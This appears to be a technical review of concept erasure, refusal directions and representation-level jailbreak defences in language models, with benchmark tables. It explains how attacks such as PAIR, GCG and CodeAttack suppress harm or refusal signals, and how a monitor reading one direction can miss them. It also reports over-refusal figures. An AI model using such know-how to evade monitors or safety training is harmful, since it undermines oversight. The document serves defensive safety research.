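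Subtracting S from the first coordinate would have been enough, because it gives (N, N), which is independent of the label. LEACE makes this edit because it accounts for how the coordinates vary together. In Jin and colleagues' simulations with large samples, the repeated procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs on unmixed coordinates, but ran for at least two rounds in all 20 runs on each of five mixtures.

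If a defender has to delete thirty directions before probes fail, that does not show that harm occupies thirty dimensions. Some of those directions may have held only harmless information, which the model lost unnecessarily.

### An impossibility theorem and a counterexample

Yang and colleagues also put forward a theorem about erasure that would defeat every classifier. They measure the damage done by an edit r as its distortion,

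J(r) = E‖r(X) − X‖²

with the option of weighting some coordinates more than others. X has to carry some information about the label Z. Their claim is that every non-constant edit whose output is independent of Z has a higher distortion than the edit that replaces every representation with the overall average, E[X]. The least damaging way to erase harm would then be to erase everything, and they conclude that no edit can perfectly erase harmful concepts while preserving benign information.

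A two-coordinate example refutes the claim. Let X = (Z, B), where Z is the harm label and B is a harmless property, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The output of the edit r(Z, B) = (0, B) is independent of Z but still varies with B, so the edit is not constant. It moves each prompt a distance of 1, so its distortion is 1. The constant edit that sends every prompt to (0, 0) also deletes B, and its distortion is 2.

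The error is in the proof's treatment of a cross-term. With μ for the overall average, the distortion expands to

J(r) = E‖r(X) − μ‖² + E‖X − μ‖² − 2E[(r(X) − μ) · (X − μ)]

The second term is the distortion of the constant edit. The cross-term at the end need not be zero, because r(X) is computed from X and can be correlated with X even if it is independent of the label. The proof takes the cross-term to be zero. If it were, any non-constant edit would do worse by the size of the first term, and the theorem would follow. In the counterexample, the three terms are 1, 2 and −2.

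This criticism concerns the theorem as stated in May 2025 and on the project's web page. The team revised the paper in July 2026 and retitled it *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. In the new abstract, they still call erasure without loss of benign utility infeasible in the general nonlinear setting. In their lay summary, they say only that entangled concepts make such erasure difficult, which is easier to defend.

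### How much perfect erasure has to destroy

Fairness researchers had already studied the least damaging edit of this kind, because they want predictions to be independent of attributes such as sex. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) describes a repair that maps each group's distribution onto a common one. The best common distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre, which minimises the average squared distance that the groups' members must be moved. For single-number predictions, *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that no edit that makes the predictions independent of the attribute has a lower squared distortion. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) gives the same characterisation for supervised learning with squared error.

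For the four prompts, the repair moves harmful A and harmless A to their midpoint, (2, 2.5), and harmful B and harmless B to theirs, (5, 1.5). Each new point represents one harmful and one harmless prompt, so no classifier can do better than chance. Achieving independence this way produces a distortion of 8.75, compared with 7.0 for linear guardedness with LEACE and 11.25 for replacing every representation with the average.

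Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, measure what survives in bits of information instead of distance. They prove that if an edited representation is independent of the label, it can hold at most

H(X | Z)

bits about the original. This is the uncertainty about the representation that remains for someone who already knows the label. It takes 2 bits to identify one of the four prompts and the label supplies 1 of them, so at most 1 bit can survive. The midpoint edit reaches this limit, because it still shows which pair a prompt belongs to.

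Their proof assumes a finite number of possible representations, with none shared by harmful and harmless prompts. They expect an edit to reach the limit when the representations can be paired one to one, so that each harmful representation is as common among harmful prompts as its partner is among harmless ones. This pairing is impossible if one representation accounts for 90% of harmful prompts while the harmless prompts are spread evenly across theirs. A randomised edit can still erase the label perfectly in that case, but it retains less information.

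The experiments in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* agree with the theory. On simulated data, LEACE kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while two earlier nonlinear erasers hid the concept but lost much of the other information. The paper's new method reached the theoretical limit when the groups matched. But it requires the distribution of representations in each group, which the researchers had to estimate from samples for real text embeddings.

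Counting bits also doesn't show which information survives. The count would be the same if the midpoint edit had paired harmful A with harmless B instead. A language model that receives a midpoint cannot tell whether the user asked for a fraudulent e-mail or for the harmless request paired with it. The surviving bit identifies the original only when combined with the label, which the edit has removed.

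The impossibility claim does hold in part for harmless properties that are correlated with harm. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common, and that 80% of the harmful ones involve chemistry but only 20% of the harmless ones do. If the edited representation still revealed the topic, guessing "harmful" for chemistry and "harmless" for everything else would be right 80% of the time. Perfect erasure must therefore remove some information about the topic. Any classifier that predicts the topic from the edited representation must then label the same share q of both groups as chemistry. It is wrong for at least |0.8 − q| of the harmful prompts and |q − 0.2| of the harmless ones, which average at least 0.3. No edit that achieves perfect erasure can therefore allow the topic to be identified more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The unavoidable loss grows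 with the correlation and is zero when there is none, as with B in the counterexample.

### Erasing what a nonlinear probe can find

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar take a practical approach to nonlinear erasure in MANCE, published in July 2026. They train a small neural network to detect the concept and compute the direction in which each representation would have to change to lower the detector's output. They restrict this direction to those in which similar natural representations also vary, then remove the representation's component along it. Each step moves the representation by at most a fixed fraction of the average distance to its nearest natural representations. After every eight steps they train a new detector, because removing the most obvious signal can expose a fainter one.

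The strongest version of the method, MANCE++, first runs two linear erasers. One is LEACE, and the other deletes the two directions in which the groups differ most in how their coordinates vary together, a difference LEACE misses when the label is ab. In that example, the two directions span the whole plane, so this step would delete everything, although deleting b alone would make the representation independent of the label. When there are thousands of coordinates, deleting two directions removes little of the representation.

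Avitan and colleagues tested erasers in 119 settings, 39 of them on text. The text settings cover three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety) in 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, always at the middle layer. For safety, the label to erase came from a dataset of paired answers rated for safety, and the information to preserve was which answer was more helpful. After each edit, the researchers trained a new two-layer network to recover the concept. Leakage is the difference, in percentage points, between this network's accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

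LEACE left about 18 points of leakage on average. MANCE++ left 1.6 points when accuracy on the preserved information could fall by at most one point, and 0.0 points when it could fall by up to ten. The 1.6-point average covers only 33 of the 39 settings, because every edit in the other six exceeded the one-point limit. On safety, MANCE++ reduced the network's accuracy to chance in 11 of the 13 models.

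This is good evidence that the trade-off between erasing the concept and preserving everything else is less severe than Yang and colleagues' theorem implies. It is weaker evidence that the erasure is perfect. Avitan and colleagues describe their leakage figures as measurements under one probing procedure, not a guarantee that nobody could recover the concept. They also seem to have used the test data to pick which step of each run to report, which would inflate the results of any method with many steps to choose from. Probe accuracy also does not measure whether an edited model would refuse a harmful request or be able to answer it.

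### When harm moves to another axis

Erasure that is perfect for one distribution of prompts may not be perfect for another. In the four-prompt example, the harmful average differs from the harmless one by (3, 4). Suppose an attacker puts requests inside role-plays, where harmful prompts average (6, −1) and harmless ones average (2, 2). These averages differ by (4, −3), which is at right angles to (3, 4).

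Harmful and harmless role-plays both average 2.8 along the old harmfulness direction, so a probe with its cut-off at 3.7 would place both averages on the harmless side. Projecting out that direction makes the averages for direct requests equal, as guaranteed, but does not change the difference between the role-play averages. On the remaining coordinate, 0.8x − 0.6y, harmful role-plays average 5.4 and harmless ones 0.4, so the gap is still 5.

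Projection leaves less of the new difference when the shift is less extreme. The fraction left is sin θ, where θ is the angle between the new difference and the deleted direction. If the role-play averages differed by (4, 3), θ would be about 16 degrees and 28% of the difference would remain.

Adding role-plays to the data does not fix an eraser that deletes a single direction. With equal numbers of direct requests and role-plays, the pooled harmful and harmless averages differ by (3.5, 0.5). Deleting that direction makes the pooled averages equal, so linear guardedness holds for the mixture. But on the remaining coordinate, harmful direct requests average 3.5 more than harmless ones, and harmful role-plays average 3.5 less. These gaps cancel when the two formats are pooled, but within each format 71% of the original difference survives. A later layer that can tell a role-play from a direct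 request can use that difference.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* found leftovers of this kind in real data, though in images rather than text. Its experiments applied LEACE to the representations of four vision models, and in all four, one facial attribute often remained readable among pictures that shared another. The paper also proves that some leftovers are unavoidable. Suppose a second property is correlated with the erased concept, as chemistry would be with harm. If a linear probe can still read that property, examples with and without the concept cannot have the same average representation both overall and within each value of the property.

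Its remedy is a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each subgroup. For direct requests and role-plays, this means deleting two directions, which would be a small loss in a space of 4,096 dimensions. However, the defender has to know the subgroups in advance, and an attacker can invent a format that nobody has labelled. Nonlinear erasers have the same limitation. MANCE's detectors learn from a sample of prompts, and the midpoint edit is undefined for any prompt whose representation was not among the original four.

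### The concentration corollary

Because nonlinear erasure is difficult, Yang and colleagues change the model to make linear erasure sufficient. Their method, COCA, trains the model to name a harmful concept before refusing. A corollary in the May 2025 version of the paper supports the idea that, if training concentrates harm in a linear subspace, a linear edit should be able to remove it with little damage elsewhere. This is plausible, and true in the simple case of X = (Z, B), but the argument for more general representations relies on two approximations.

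The corollary relies in part on a first-order expansion, which replaces a curved function with its tangent at a chosen point. When harm is the product ab, the tangent at (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so the approximation contains no harm signal even though the exact label is recoverable. The tangent at (1, 1) is a + b − 1, which is correct at that point but gives −3 at (−1, −1), where the true value is 1. The expansion is accurate only if the boundary between harmful and harmless is already close to flat over the whole range of representations that prompts produce. COCA is meant to make the boundary flat, and because the corollary assumes this result, it cannot be evidence that COCA achieves it.

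The other approximation is that the covariance of the representations is nearly isotropic, meaning that they vary by about the same amount in every direction. If so, the difference between the averages points the same way as the weights of the best linear probe, and ordinary projection works as well as LEACE. In Jin and colleagues' example of (S + N, N), the averages differ along (1, 0) while the probe's weights are (1, −1), an angle of 45 degrees. Deleting the direction between the averages removes harm completely, but deleting the probe's direction leaves it 65% readable.

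Real representations are probably far from isotropic. MANCE is based on the opposite assumption, that they concentrate near a thin, curved surface. When Avitan and colleagues allowed edits in any direction instead of only natural ones, leakage rose to between 6 and 10 points. Their models had not gone through COCA's training, which might change the result. Both approximations would be reasonable for a model whose harmful and harmless prompts formed two round clusters, with jailbreaks falling inside the harmful one. Researchers can check for this by recording the representations of harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts.

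## Where harmful, harmless and jailbreak prompts lie inside models

In plots of a chat model's representations, harmful and harmless prompts usually form two separate clusters, and successful jailbreaks tend to lie between them. Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, plotted the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. They recorded the final layer's representation of the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these representations varied most. They plotted 100 other harmful requests on the same axes, along with versions of those requests produced by two white-box attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, and one black-box attack, PAIR.

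In Llama-2-7B, the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters were about 90 units apart. The table shows how far each group's centre lay from the harmless centre, measured along the line between the two clusters.

| Prompts in Llama-2-7B | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original requests | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Failed attacks | 72.6 | 74.9 | 37.5 |
| Successful attacks | 45.5 | 46.1 | 28.9 |

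For each attack, the successes lay nearer the harmless cluster than the failures did. But PAIR's failures lay nearer to it than the successes of GCG or AutoDAN, so position along this line can't be the only thing that determines whether a jailbreak works. Some of PAIR's failures may no longer have been harmful requests, because Lin and colleagues counted off-topic replies as failures. The pattern was also much weaker in some other cases, such as Llama-3-8B, where GCG's successes and failures were only 2.3 units apart on a line about 75 units long.

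### What a two-dimensional plot leaves out

The two plotted directions account for 50.43% of the variance among the ordinary prompts in Llama-2-7B, so the plot omits about half of it. The plot may omit more of the variance among jailbreaks, because Lin and colleagues chose the axes using ordinary prompts. Features peculiar to jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting, appear only to the extent that they align with those axes. A jailbreak plotted halfway between the clusters could therefore be far from both in the model's full representation space.

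A signal can also be reliable while accounting for little of the variance. In Gemma-7B, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts made up only 8% of the variance in the full representation. Lin and colleagues conclude that this model cannot distinguish the two kinds of prompt, which they attribute to a lack of explicit safety training. But Arditi and colleagues class the same model as safety-trained, and the difference between its average representations of harmful and harmless prompts gave them a direction that controls its refusals. The model therefore seems to represent the distinction.

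A plot of this kind also cannot show that the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts is curved. Suppose that four harmful prompts have the representations (3, 0, 1), (−3, 0, 1), (0, 3, 1) and (0, −3, 1), and that four harmless ones have (0.5, 0, −1), (−0.5, 0, −1), (0, 0.5, −1) and (0, −0.5, −1). The variance is about 2.3 in each of the first two coordinates and 1 in the third, so a two-dimensional plot made by principal component analysis keeps the first two and drops the third. In the plot, the harmful prompts surround the harmless ones, and only a curve can separate them. In the full space, a plane separates them, because the third coordinate is 1 for every harmful prompt and −1 for every harmless one.

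A straight line that separates two groups in the plot is more informative. Each plotted coordinate is a weighted sum of the original ones, so a flat boundary also separates the groups in the full space, at least for the prompts plotted.

Evidence that the boundary is curved would require a nonlinear classifier to clearly outperform a linear one on new prompts. Without such a test, a few hundred prompts with 4,096 coordinates each are not enough, because a flat surface can almost always separate two groups that small. The same caution applies to the three clusters plotted for SafeInt, a defence that trains edits to representations, and to COCA's plot of layer 16.

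### What probes find in jailbreaks

Probes avoid the problem of missing dimensions because they can use every coordinate. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained probes at each layer of three Llama models and two Vicuna models. They used 400 prompts and held out 30% for testing. The harmful prompts came from a public dataset, and GPT-4 rewrote each one as a similar harmless request. For example, a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. From about layer 10 of Llama-2-7B onward, the probes classified around 99% of the test prompts correctly.

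He and colleagues then applied the probes to successful jailbreaks from seven attack methods. Most looked safe in roughly the first ten layers. Over the last ten layers of Llama-2-7B, jailbreaks from ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception continued to look safe, while those from AutoDAN and PAIR came to look harmful.

The early-layer results deserve less weight because the probes reached full accuracy only around layer 10. The later-layer results are stronger evidence, but jailbreaks are out-of-distribution for a probe trained on plain questions. A linear probe labels every input harmful or harmless, even one unlike anything in its training data. The probe may also have learned something narrower than harm, such as the difference between verbs like "steal" and "protect".

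It is also unclear whether the probes learned to detect harmful prompts or upcoming refusals. When He and colleagues translated the probes' directions into words from the model's vocabulary, two of their three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" and "certain" at the safe end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the harmful end. They take this as confirmation that the directions represent safety. But these words belong to the reply, so they would also be expected if the probes had detected upcoming refusals. Testing the probes on ordinary prompts cannot show which they detected, because a safety-trained model refuses nearly all harmful prompts and answers nearly all harmless ones.

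### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues looked at harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, they compared two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply. The second comes later because chat software adds a few formatting markers after the request.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly lay with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay with other harmless ones. After the markers that follow the request, the accepted harmful requests instead lay with requests that the model answers, and the refused harmless ones lay with those it refuses. The markers seem to help produce refusals, since removing them reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

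The direction between harmful and harmless requests at the earlier position also differs from the direction between refused and accepted requests at the later position (the refusal direction). In Llama-2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. For comparison, the representations of refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues used the earlier position to check whether jailbreaks hide a prompt's harmfulness. They averaged the representations of 100 harmful examples and, separately, of 100 harmless ones, then tested whether successful jailbreaks lay closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. The table gives the percentage that did, with the results from all layers combined.

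| Model | GCG | Persuasive rewording | Prompt templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

By this measure, most of the jailbreaks still registered as harmful, although persuasion often also lowered the harm signal. The percentages depend on using a cut-off midway in similarity between the two averages, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right cut-off may be elsewhere.

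### Do the findings conflict?

The findings are mostly compatible. If the last token before the reply mainly carries information about refusal, a successful jailbreak will resemble a harmless prompt at that token because the model is about to answer both. The resemblance is then weak evidence about whether the model represents the jailbreak prompt as harmful.

A small experiment by Arditi and colleagues fits this account. They ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen-1.8B unchanged, with one successful white-box attack applied, and with random text of the same length added. The attack reduced the activations' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while the random text left it high. Arditi and colleagues contrast this result with a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, in which attacks of the same kind barely changed the representation of harmfulness. Kumar and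 Ahuja (2026) report in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* that the 2023 paper found the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

*HARC* (2026) measures a model's harm and refusal signals separately and finds that jailbreaks affect them in different ways. DAN, a hand-written jailbreak, lowers the refusal signal and leaves the harm signal intact. PAIR lowers the harm signal while the refusal signal is active. CodeAttack lowers both, and its prompts end up close to harmless ones.

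The plots and the probes seem to disagree only on PAIR. Both groups studied Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues found PAIR's successes closer to the harmless cluster than those of any other attack, but He and colleagues' probes classified PAIR's prompts as harmful in the final layers. The pattern in *HARC* may explain why. If Lin and colleagues' last token came at the end of the request, they would have measured the lowered harm signal, and if He and colleagues' came after the markers, they would have measured the active refusal signal. This is a guess, and the two groups also used different PAIR prompts.

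*HARC* also reports that, for DAN and PAIR, both signals return strongly once the model is writing the harmful reply, but too late to change the reply. This gives some reason to hope that circuit breakers can interrupt a harmful reply even if the prompt disguised the harm. The result for CodeAttack is less encouraging, because its replies lie in a region of moderate activation, apart from both ordinary harmful replies and harmless ones.

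### Directions that control refusal

Researchers have to change a signal and observe what the model does to find out whether the model uses it. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at every layer and at each marker after the request, then picked the candidate that worked best on a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. A good candidate had to stop refusals when they deleted it and cause refusals when they added it, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

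The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Projecting out the chosen direction at every layer and token made them refuse far fewer and produce unsafe replies. In a test on 100 harmless prompts, adding the direction at a single layer induced refusals. Gemma-7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

That reply could mean that the direction represents danger, or that it represents refusal and the model made up a reason for refusing. Arditi and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish them by adding a question to each request about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise.

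The normal answer for harmless requests is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction in Qwen2 shifted the answers towards "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Results were similar in the other models.

The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is less clear that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is itself a kind of refusal, so the refusal direction may push the model towards that word however it judges the request. In fact, subtracting this direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", which is the wrong answer.

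Later work has questioned whether there is only one refusal direction. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) credits Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) with identifying several independent ones. Kumar and Ahuja say the same work used numerical optimisation to find a subspace that gives better control over refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) also argues against a single direction. It treats steering and projection as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but does not claim that they establish causal mediation.

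These results do not contradict the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, because several directions can pass the same test. Suppose a later layer triggers a refusal whenever u + w exceeds 1, where u and w are scores along two perpendicular directions. Harmful requests have u = w = 0.8, and harmless ones have zero for both. Deleting either score lowers the total for a harmful request to 0.8 and stops the refusal, while adding 1.6 to either score makes the model refuse a harmless request. A researcher who tested only u would find that it controls refusal completely. But an attack that reduced w to zero would also succeed, and a monitor that measured only u would detect no change.

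### Restoring refusal one change at a time

Kumar and Ahuja study individual jailbreaks by pairing each successful one with a plain version of the same harmful request that the model refuses. They then look for a small set of changes to the jailbreak's representations that makes the model refuse again. Their method, LOCA, takes candidate directions for these changes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each representation from a few directions in a long list. Researchers can label a direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

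LOCA estimates the effect of replacing the jailbreak's score with the plain request's score, for every token and direction. It makes the change that should bring the model's first word closest to the original refusal, then recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times. In Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, and only from layer 36 onwards. Two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja adapted for comparison usually failed even after 20 changes.

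Success here means the reply starts with the same word as the refusal, which is easy to check but, as Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge, not always reliable. LOCA also makes the single change that looks best at each step, so it may miss a smaller set of changes that would also work.

In the early layers of Llama, most of the selected tokens belonged to the user's request. By the middle layers, the selection had shifted towards punctuation and the markers after the request. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' account, in which refusal forms late in the prompt from information gathered earlier.

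LOCA rests on the premise that different jailbreaks succeed through different concepts. Kumar and Ahuja support this with earlier work, including that of Zhao and colleagues, and with one detailed case of their own, an AutoDAN jailbreak that asked how to acquire firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a direction that is active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a direction active on harmless requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak had both hidden the harm and made the request look like routine programming. At layer 3 the same jailbreak needed five changes, the last of which strengthened a direction associated with harmless questions, and they suspect that they have misread what it represents. One case cannot show how much the responsible concepts vary across the 35 attack methods in their dataset, though the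 three patterns in *HARC* also suggest that they do vary. (JBShield, a defence that extracts separate "toxic" and "jailbreak" concepts, applies the same correction to all prompts it flags.)

### Erasing refusal and erasing harm

A defender trying to erase harmful concepts can easily erase the refusal signal by accident. If they compare the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts at the last token before the reply and delete the difference, they may be deleting mostly refusal.

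Erasing the harm signal removes information about harmfulness that the model's refusals may depend on. A separate monitor that reads the harm signal would also fail, though it could still work if only the refusal signal were missing.

Fine-tuning can remove refusal while leaving the harm signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm signal in their representations at the end of the request was almost as strong as before. A monitor could therefore still use the signal to detect harmful requests, but a probe can be misleading as evidence of safety, since its reading hardly changed when the models stopped acting on the signal.

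*HARC* proposes a more promising approach, which is to preserve the harm signal and tie refusal to it more closely. This should help against jailbreaks like DAN, which leave the harm signal intact, but it offers less protection against persuasion or CodeAttack, which can weaken the signal itself.

### Harmless terms close to unsafe ones

A defender who wants to erase harmful content must decide how many directions to delete. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction differs between categories of risk, whereas the refusal direction stays much the same. Deleting only one harmfulness direction will therefore miss some kinds of harm, but each extra direction deleted may also carry harmless meaning.

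Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured this trade-off in image generators, which use a text encoder to turn prompts into vectors. They worked mainly with the encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose summary vector for a prompt has 768 coordinates. They collected 30 terms for each of seven unsafe categories, including violence, hate and self-harm. They compared these with ordinary harmless terms and with harmless terms that have alarming associations, drawn from combat sports, military history, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery.

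A linear classifier trained to separate unsafe terms from ordinary harmless ones caught 94.5% of unsafe terms that it had not seen before. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of the ordinary harmless terms and 27.0% of the harmless terms with alarming associations. A defence that used this boundary would make the same errors.

Park and colleagues then deleted a subspace fitted to the unsafe terms of all seven categories. They measured how similar each term's vector was to its original and how many of its ten nearest neighbours it kept. The unsafe terms changed most, as intended, but the nearby harmless terms changed more than the ordinary ones. Deleting a larger subspace did more damage to the nearby terms and began to damage the ordinary ones too. Two other text encoders showed the same trends.

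A small subspace can miss unsafe content because the unsafe categories have little in common. On a scale where 1 means that two subspaces coincide, the subspaces of different unsafe categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, compared with 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and 0.076 for groups of dog breeds. When Park and colleagues fitted a subspace to six unsafe categories, it captured much less of the seventh than of those six, and adding directions to the subspace did not close the gap.

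The unsafe terms also reportedly spread across about 187 effective directions. This figure partly reflects the length of the list, because 210 terms can spread across at most 209 directions once centred. A list of 210 assorted harmless terms might give a similar number.

Park and colleagues' alternative, CALM, pairs each unsafe term with a harmless counterpart. For each prompt, it selects up to three relevant categories and shifts only the tokens on the unsafe side towards the harmless counterparts. It makes a second correction while the model generates the image. In three trials of 30 prompts each, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time against CALM and 45.6% of the time against a single projection applied to every prompt. Park and colleagues used a nudity detector to judge whether attacks succeeded, so the comparison covers only one of the seven categories. They say that attackers with full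 access to the defence remain a harder problem.

The figures may not carry over to chat models. An image generator of this kind does not rely on recognising harm to refuse requests, so it loses less when unsafe content is erased. The experiment also used only isolated words and short phrases. A chat model processes whole requests, and the added context may help it distinguish a question about treating a stab wound from one about inflicting it. A projection destroys more harmless meaning when harmless requests vary more along the deleted directions, and researchers would have to measure that variation in the chat model itself.

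## Tests against fixed sets of jailbreaks

Researchers test whether a change to representations makes a model safer by running jailbreaks on the changed model. A benchmark such as HarmBench supplies the harmful requests, usually a few hundred, and researchers combine each one with every attack on a list. Some attacks use the same prompts for all models and others generate new prompts for each model, but researchers don't redesign the attacks to suit the defence. A judge model then labels the replies, and the share it labels harmful is the attack success rate (ASR). Separate tests in subjects such as mathematics and coding measure whether the defence has made the model less capable.

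A high attack success rate (ASR) in such a test shows that a defence fails, but a low ASR is weaker evidence that it works, because the test covers only the attacks on the list.

### The 2024 test of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues tested representation rerouting (RR) on two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2. They used nine attacks, none of which was used in training. Four need only black-box access. A fifth, prefilling, needs some control over the software that runs the model, and the other four are white-box attacks.

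| Attack | Access | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 with RR | Mistral before | Mistral with RR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (direct request) | Black-box | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Hand-written prompts | Black-box | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| TAP-T | Black-box | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | Black-box | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Translation | Black-box | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
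| Prefilling | Software | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| AutoDAN | White-box | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
| GCG | White-box | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Input embedding | White-box | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Representation attack | White-box | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average | | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The averages include direct requests. Over the nine attacks alone, Llama-3's ASR fell from 40.9% to 4.1%. Much of that drop came from attacks that need unusual access to the model, since the average over the four black-box attacks fell from 15.9% to 3.3%. PAIR remained the most effective of those four, and it still succeeded against Mistral almost a quarter of the time.

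Another Mistral model, which its developers had trained against GCG, resisted that attack slightly better than RR did, with an ASR of 7.8%. But PAIR succeeded against it 59.9% of the time, which supports the argument for aiming a defence at harmful outputs instead of particular attacks.

The translation results also fit the argument. With RR, Llama-3's ASR was between 2.9% and 5.0% in each of six languages, from Italian to Guarani. Mistral's ASR was higher in Thai, at 12.8%.

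The defence reduced general ability only slightly. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3, though scores on one of the six, HellaSwag, fell by about two points in each model. Over-refusal rose more noticeably. Llama-3 refused 6.2% of 500 ordinary requests from real users, up from 2.2%. Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

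Zou and colleagues also tested probes, which monitor a model's representations without changing them. They trained the probes on the same data as RR, stopped the reply as soon as a probe flagged a token as harmful, and set the threshold so that the probes interrupted about as many ordinary requests as RR did. Over direct requests and four of the attacks, Llama-3's average ASR was 32.6% with no defence, 9.0% with a linear probe, 6.8% with a small neural network as the probe, and 3.1% with RR. Monitoring alone gave most of the reduction that RR did, at least against attackers who did not know that the probe was there.

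"Unseen" has a limited meaning in this test. Zou and colleagues removed training requests that closely resembled HarmBench's, but they chose RR's settings based on how it did against attacks on HarmBench's validation set. They also tested only single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply.

### From plain requests to jailbreaks

The 2024 test covers one method. Yang and colleagues compared five on the same prompts, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained LoFiT and ReFT on 10,000 illegal requests with ordinary refusals and 60,000 helpful exchanges. CAST, ACE and RR used their own procedures. (Other rows of their comparison concern models trained with COCA.)

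The in-distribution prompts were 400 plain harmful requests that had the same form as the training requests but came from different datasets. The out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts were six sets of black-box jailbreaks. The figures below are ASRs in per cent, except in the last row, which gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Prompts | LoFiT | ReFT | CAST | ACE | RR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
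| Plain requests (400) | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (64) | 71.8 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| JailbreakChat (200) | 47.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 1.0 |
| SelfCipher (200) | 20.5 | 19.5 | 27.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Completion (200) | 24.0 | 12.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| CodeAttack (200) | 77.0 | 83.0 | 80.5 | 10.5 | 40.0 |
| WildChat jailbreaks (207) | 29.3 | 28.5 | 15.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of the six jailbreak sets | 44.9 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
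| GSM8K accuracy | 54.7 | 55.2 | 54.5 | 7.3 | 55.4 |

LoFiT, ReFT and CAST appear to defend well against plain harmful requests but poorly against jailbreaks. CAST's design would suggest this result, because its only test of the prompt uses a direction computed from plain harmful requests. LoFiT and ReFT were also trained on plain requests, and their training didn't reward recognising the same requests in disguise. The pattern was almost identical when Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen-2.5-7B, with the three methods averaging between 39% and 40% on the jailbreaks.

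These methods can also refuse harmless questions while failing to block jailbreaks. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LoFiT refused 32.8% of 250 harmless questions and gave harmful replies to 40.0% of the jailbreaks. A model that was simply too strict or too lenient would not make both errors. This one seems to have learned to react to alarming words.

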